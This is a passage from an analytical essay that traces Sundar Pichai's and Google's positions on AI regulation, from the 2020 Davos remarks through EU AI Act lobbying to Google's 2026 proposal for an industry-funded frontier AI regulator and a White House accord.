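Pichai returned to the theme in a *New York Times* interview at the end of March 2023, saying that because AI affects everyone, "the collective will come over time to tackle all of this responsibly". Meyer (2023), in *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up and be more clear*, called this "dangerously rose-tinted" and replied that humanity is not solving the climate emergency. Meyer is more convincing than Pichai on whether agreement is likely, but slow progress on climate is not a reason to think agreement on AI is unnecessary.

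By April 2023 Pichai had moved to calling for treaties, the most demanding kind of international alignment. According to CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), he said in a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 16 April that society needed economic rules for AI, penalties for misuse and "treaties among nations" to keep the technology safe. The quoted wording is the narrator's, and the broadcast did not include the climate comparison. Neowin's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for global AI regulations* describes a separate clip in which he treats AI as a matter of national security and expects global treaties to develop over time.

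City A.M.'s *How AI is proving a virtual nightmare for Google boss* reported that Pichai wanted scrutiny similar to the frameworks for nuclear arms. That comparison reflects the rivalry between states better than the comparison with climate change does, and it introduces the idea of inspection. Michael Davis, of the University of Technology Sydney, doubted that it would work for AI. One difficulty is that inspectors can weigh and seal uranium but can't track software in the same way.

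Fortune (2023) reported that Pichai wrote another article in the *Financial Times* a month later, saying that "Increased international cooperation will be key" and that the United States and Europe should work together. This was much closer to what he had said in his Brussels speech than to a call for a treaty.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have made several agreements on AI since 2019, mostly about values.

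| Date | Agreement | Kind of alignment | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | Values | 42 countries at first; the G20, including China, endorsed similar principles in June |
| June 2020 | Global Partnership on AI | Shared research and policy advice | 14 countries and the EU at first, without China |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit | Values and a shared view of the risks | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
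| May 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Binding treaty | The US, UK and EU signed that September; China did not |
| February 2025 | Paris AI summit statement | Values | About 60 countries, including China; the US and UK declined |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, came nearest to what Pichai seemed to predict. Its convention requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security and lets each country decide how to deal with private companies. The United States has signed but not ratified it. The Global Partnership merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. The summits have continued, with meetings in Seoul in May 2024 and New Delhi in February 2026, but have not produced a treaty.

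The United States and the EU attempted the alignment that Pichai had urged in Brussels. They set up a Trade and Technology Council in 2021 and in December 2022 published a joint plan for evaluating AI risks. But only the EU passed a comprehensive AI law, and in September 2025 an American official told the United Nations that his country rejected centralised global governance of AI.

China had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation two months earlier. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has loosened the limits at times. The two countries' clearest joint commitment on AI safety came in November 2024, when their presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of December 2026, no AI treaty binds the United States, the EU and China together.

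Pichai gave no date for convergence beyond "down the line", so his prediction can't be proved wrong yet. The Paris Agreement came 23 years after the UN's first climate convention. But the record so far supports only his more modest remark that countries' principles have a lot in common, and gives little support to the idea that common principles or a common danger will lead rival governments to accept binding rules.

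### A patchwork of laws

A company that sells worldwide has an interest in uniform rules, strict or not, because each additional set of tests and paperwork costs it money. The public cares more about how well the rules protect people. Suppose one country allows a hiring tool's error rates to differ by at most 5 percentage points between groups, and another allows 10. The developer saves money if both countries adopt the same limit, but if that limit is 10, applicants in the stricter country lose protection.

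The two interests coincide when countries share methods but each choose their own level of protection. If two countries accept the same bias test but set their own pass marks, the developer runs it once, regulators can compare results, and smaller firms that can't afford a compliance team in every country can compete more easily. The interests also coincide on harms that spread across borders, where a gap in one country's law endangers people elsewhere. They diverge when a common rule limits how strict a government may be. Differences between laws can also be useful, since governments learn from one another's mistakes.

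Pichai later worried about a patchwork of rules inside the United States. In late November 2025 he warned that more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures could make it harder for American companies to compete, and that the country risked falling behind China, according to Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China*. By April 2026 he was saying that "America must take the lead" in AI, as Business Today's *Sundar Pichai’s AI warning* (2026) reported. At Davos he had treated the risk of a split with China as a reason for common rules, but he now used competition with China as a reason to keep the rules from becoming a burden. A single national law could still be strict and leave states free to go further, although companies save the most if states can't add their own requirements.

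## The charge of self-interest and the industry's later calls

A company that operates worldwide gains from uniform rules, and journalists suspected from the start that Pichai was asking for what suited Google. The Washington Post joked that embracing regulation had become fashionable among Silicon Valley executives, provided that the rules were "written on their terms". Its article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Google's Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020), lists several executives who had called for regulation before Pichai. Tim Cook of Apple had asked for privacy rules aimed at data brokers, Brad Smith of Microsoft for limits on facial recognition, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook for several kinds of regulation, as an alternative to breaking up his company.

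### The reaction in 2020

At Davos, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also wanted principles to govern how companies develop AI. Ginni Rometty, who ran IBM, wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses rather than for the technology as a whole. Bloomberg's reporters thought the executives were changing the subject. Two years earlier, the industry had come to Davos to show remorse over election interference, extremist content and tax avoidance. Now its leaders were warning that AI needed regulating "rather than the companies themselves", according to the South China Morning Post's version of the report, *Tech CEOs in Davos dodge issues by warning audiences about AI*.

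That contrast is a little unfair, since any law on AI is a law on the companies that make or use it. But a rule against biased hiring software would have done nothing about Google's power in search and advertising, for which European antitrust officials were fining it.

The Next Web's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) is more hostile. It accuses Pichai of wanting governments to regulate his competitors' AI but not his own. Google made no money from deepfakes and was behind Amazon, Palantir and Microsoft in surveillance, so Pichai risked little by using these as his two examples of harm. The point about the examples is good, but the article overlooks Pichai's call for new rules on self-driving cars, one of Alphabet's own businesses.

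Stefan Heumann, of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, was more sympathetic to the commercial motive, arguing that companies should not have to choose between ethics and profit. Facial recognition is an example of that choice. Google's chairman had said in 2011 that the company was holding the technology back because people could use it "in a very bad way". Without a law, Google's restraint had mainly left the market to Clearview AI, a less scrupulous company that was working with 600 law enforcement agencies by January 2020.

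### What the accusation could mean

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests rather than the public's. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. Someone who accuses Pichai of attempting regulatory capture could mean that he wanted no regulation, weak rules, or rules that would hurt Google's rivals.

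Insincerity is the hardest charge to prove, because only Pichai knows what he wanted. The best evidence would be that Google privately opposed every binding rule while he publicly asked for them. Evidence that Google wanted weak rules could come from the duties it asked lawmakers to delete. Evidence that it wanted to hurt rivals would come from duties that Google already met or could easily afford, but that its competitors could not.

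A weak rule can still hurt a large company's smaller rivals. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to buy an annual audit for $2 million. A company with $400 billion in revenue would barely notice the expense, while a start-up with $20 million would spend a tenth of its revenue. A much stricter law could spare the start-up if it exempted small firms.

Harm to a rival does not prove regulatory capture either. A ban on scraping people's photographs to build face databases would have hurt Clearview and helped Google, but the public had good reasons to want one.

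### General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act provides the best test, because some of Google's private lobbying on it has become public. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, obtained documents through freedom of information requests. The group is critical of Google, but many of the passages it quotes are Google's own words.

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use, which left open how to treat general-purpose systems, such as large language models, that customers can adapt to almost anything. In 2022 the French government, then chairing the talks between member states, proposed duties for the developers of these systems. Google complained to the Commission that this "completely shifts the burden" to developers. In a paper of 11 July 2022, it argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk", and that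 developers would find the Act's rules on data, human oversight and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice", according to Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*. Marian Croak, a Google vice president, had made a similar case that April at a Google-sponsored Politico conference, where two of the members of the European Parliament working on the Act also took part.

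Google had a point, since the supplier of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use. But its customers can't retrain the model, so if the law puts every duty on them, nobody with a legal duty can fix a fault that began in training.

Google made some concessions after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In September 2023 it told member states that the Act should cover "only the most capable foundation models" (large models on which other companies build their products), and only when a customer uses them for a high-risk purpose. It wanted to limit the duty to tell people about AI-made content to deepfakes, which would have exempted text chatbots. It also called the disclosure of copyrighted training material "unnecessary and difficult to implement", as quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). By that autumn Google had met European commissioners or their staff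 ten times that year to discuss AI, more than any other lobbyist, while all civil society organisations together had held twelve such meetings.

This is strong evidence that Google wanted weaker rules than the EU was planning, but not that it wanted none. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* goes too far in accusing the companies of fighting "any form of regulation of foundation models" in private, since Google accepted some in its September paper. The companies also won less than the campaigners feared. Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report incidents. These duties apply even if no one uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

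The lobbying is also evidence against the idea that Google was trying to burden its main rivals. Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta wanted much the same exemptions as Google, and the burden would have fallen on the customers of all four companies.

Google took a similar position on compensation. In its *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*, Google told the Commission that strict liability, under which victims need not prove fault, was "unnecessary and ill-suited" to AI. It said it had seen no "real-world evidence" of problems with the existing law. Requiring such evidence is demanding, because people harmed by AI often can't find out that software played a part. The EU extended strict liability for defective products to software in 2024, but the Commission gave up on a separate AI liability law in 2025.

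### Principles, state laws and the code of practice

In February 2025, Google replaced its pledge on weapons and surveillance with a promise to develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The 2018 Principles had not allowed that trade-off for weapons. The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026) describes the revision as an update for the risks of frontier models and AI agents, but does not explain why this required dropping the pledge on weapons. The change is weak evidence about whether Pichai was sincere five years earlier, but it supports his argument that self-regulation is not enough, because Google could withdraw its promise without anyone else's approval.

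Google's position on American state laws has shifted. In 2024 it objected to California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to support a federal law overriding state rules on frontier AI. In June 2026 it wrote in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* that it had supported state laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, but that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. That is reasonable if the federal law is good, but Congress had no such law ready in 2025, so overriding the states then would have meant fewer rules, at least for a time.

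Google's decision to sign the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, is the best evidence of good faith. Early in 2025 Google cast doubt on whether it would take part, and Meta's top lobbyist refused to sign without significant changes, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Google agreed to sign that July. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first had. Google still worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign, according to Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025).

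Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was a smaller concession by Google than it may seem. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply. Still, a company that opposed all binding rules could easily have refused to sign, as Meta did.

Campaigners have since accused Google of helping to undo the Act. In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that lobbying by large technology companies had largely produced the Commission's plan to reopen it, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. Google had an interest in the plan, but European manufacturers had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, so it is hard to know how much difference Google made.

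### The calls of 2023

ChatGPT changed what the industry was asking governments to regulate. At the end of March 2023, when the podcast *Hard Fork* asked Pichai about the open letter calling for a pause, he repeated his 2020 line that AI was "too important an area not to regulate" and added that it was "also too important an area not to regulate well", as quoted by Mollman. The addition makes the line more useful to Google, which can repeat it while opposing any particular law as bad regulation.

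Explaining his doubts about a pause, Pichai said that others would carry on if Google stopped and that there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". This is Heumann's argument applied to the speed of research. It is a good reason for a law, but Pichai did not ask for one that would slow anyone down.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went much further on 16 May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits, and said the rules should not hold back smaller companies. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed at the same hearing and asked Congress to regulate uses of AI, as Rometty had in 2020.

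Licensing protects established companies more easily than other rules do, because newcomers need permission to compete. A high threshold reduces that danger only until a newcomer reaches it. The following week, Altman said of the EU's plans that "if we can't comply we will cease operating" there, though he later withdrew the threat. He was asking for strict rules in a country that had no bill ready while resisting the EU's bill, which was close to becoming law. He may have been sincere, since someone can want licences for dangerous models and still think the EU's rules are bad, but the contrast is a reason to judge such calls by how companies respond to actual bills.

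Google stayed closer to its 2020 position. Three days after the hearing, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, published *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023), which rejected calls to halt AI development as unlikely to work and asked instead for "proportional, risk-based regulation", shared industry standards and international alignment. In June Google told the US Commerce Department that it preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, with a central agency to advise them, rather than create a "Department of AI". Pichai had meanwhile agreed with Thierry Breton, a European commissioner, to work on a voluntary pact to cover the years before the AI Act took effect.

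### Google's plan for a frontier regulator

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Pichai again told the story of his family's first telephone. In *The AI Action Summit*, Pichai (2025) asked for policy that draws on existing laws and fills the gaps, and for countries to align with one another. He still urged governments to hold back, repeating his warning that "The biggest risk could be missing out," but he did not repeat his statement that AI needs to be regulated.

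The other half came back in June 2026, when Google published its *Pragmatic Approach*. It proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, which companies would pay for and a federal agency would oversee. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Any company that develops a frontier model would become a member. The plan has two stages:

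1. At first, each company publishes its own safety framework. An outside auditor checks once a year whether the company has followed it, and the company attests that it has done so before it releases a substantially new model.
2. Once the organisation has set common standards, it could require auditors to test the models themselves, mainly for their ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

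This is a large change from the company's 2023 position. It also undercuts Google's 2022 argument that general-purpose systems are not in themselves high-risk, because the organisation would check a model before anyone had chosen a use for it. Google could fairly reply that 2022 models were not capable enough to be dangerous in this way.

The first stage is weak. A company can pass the audit by doing little if its framework promises little. It may also respond to the findings before the auditor finalises the report. The report goes to the organisation in confidence, so the public would not learn which companies had failed. It also isn't clear that the audits would be compulsory at first. Google compares the organisation to bodies that enforce binding rules, but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits "voluntary". The second stage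 would be much stronger, but Google sets no date for it.

The plan poses little threat to small rivals because it covers only frontier models. Google suggests starting with models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, then replacing that threshold with a test of what a model can do. The more likely problem is that the largest developers would sit on the board of their own regulator. Independent directors and a federal veto would help if the overseeing agency had enough expertise to disagree with the companies.

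Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* raises a different objection. By proposing a special regulator for frontier models and leaving most other AI to existing law, Google helps to decide which harms lawmakers treat as AI problems. This is the most perceptive criticism of the plan. Most AI legislation in 2020 was about systems such as biased hiring software and faulty credit scoring, for which Google thinks little new law is needed. There are exceptions, since Google wants Congress to protect children who use chatbots and to require watermarks "like SynthID", its own watermark, in AI-generated content. The watermark requirement is the closest the plan comes to a rule that favours Google over its rivals, although Google also names C2PA, a standard that many companies share.

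| | Pichai, 2020 | Google, 2023 | Altman, 2023 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is regulated | Uses of AI | Uses of AI | Models above a capability threshold | Frontier models, with existing law for most other AI |
| Harm feared | Deepfakes, abuse of facial recognition | Misinformation, discrimination, misuse | Manipulation, dangerous capabilities | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction |
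| Instrument | Existing laws, new rules for gaps | Existing regulators, industry standards | Licences from a new agency | Industry-funded regulator under federal oversight |
| International form | Compatible standards, then a "global framework" | Common policies based on democratic values | A body like the nuclear inspectorate | Other countries accept American checks |

Three weeks later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a tougher version, which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) calls a "personal manifesto". In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that laboratories at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United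 States. The proposed standards body would write some tests without showing them to the laboratories, so that they couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, which would answer Pichai's 2023 question to interviewers about how one company could stop while others carried on. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, reports that Hassabis had discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and rival laboratories, and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026.

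Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published plans within the same five weeks. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single American-led body to set the standards. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the authority to block a release.

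### The White House accord

The agreement the companies signed that autumn was much weaker than any of these plans. On 29 September 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely, according to Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord does not create a regulator or any standard that a court could enforce.

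Pichai attended the accord's signing. "We have to make sure we are addressing the risks", he said, and he compared the new procedures to large corporations' financial controls, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). The comparison helps his critics, because American law requires listed companies to have those controls and holds executives responsible for false accounts. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies had strong commercial reasons to prevent failures. That is close to leaving the matter to market forces, which Pichai said in 2020 companies could not do.

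Signing the accord did not necessarily mean that Pichai had given up on regulation. A company can sign a voluntary promise while it waits for a law, and Google had proposed its own regulator only three months earlier. Amodei, who wanted much stricter rules, also signed and called the accord "a start". But Google had already made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and more than three years later the United States still had no federal law of the kind Google was proposing.

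### Resemblance and influence

A week after the signing, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* that James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, had used Pichai's phrase in a Bloomberg interview. Manyika also said, "Capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks", and that people should take any existential risk seriously. Pichai had used the phrase in an article about deepfakes and facial recognition.

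Google's later uses of the phrase clearly draw on its own earlier statements. Walker introduced it in 2023 with "As we've said before", and the company wrote "As we have long said" in its 2026 plan. Some of the ideas are older than Pichai's article. In 2019 Google asked governments to help with explainability, fairness, safety, human oversight and liability while keeping legislation limited, according to Biometric Update's *White paper lays out Google position on government involvement in AI*. This consistency is another reason to doubt that the 2020 call was meant only to impress Brussels.

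There is much less reason to think that Pichai influenced anyone else. Altman's licensing agency has little in common with the sectoral approach, and Google argued against a central AI department weeks after Altman proposed one. The 2026 plans resemble one another far more than they resemble Pichai's 2020 article. They came from the heads of competing laboratories, who faced the same government and worried about the same new capabilities, so they could have arrived at similar proposals without him. Showing influence would require more direct evidence, such as a rival or an official who cited Pichai or changed a draft after meeting him. The closest case is that the Commission redrafted its white paper in the week of his visit, but the dates make his influence unlikely even there.
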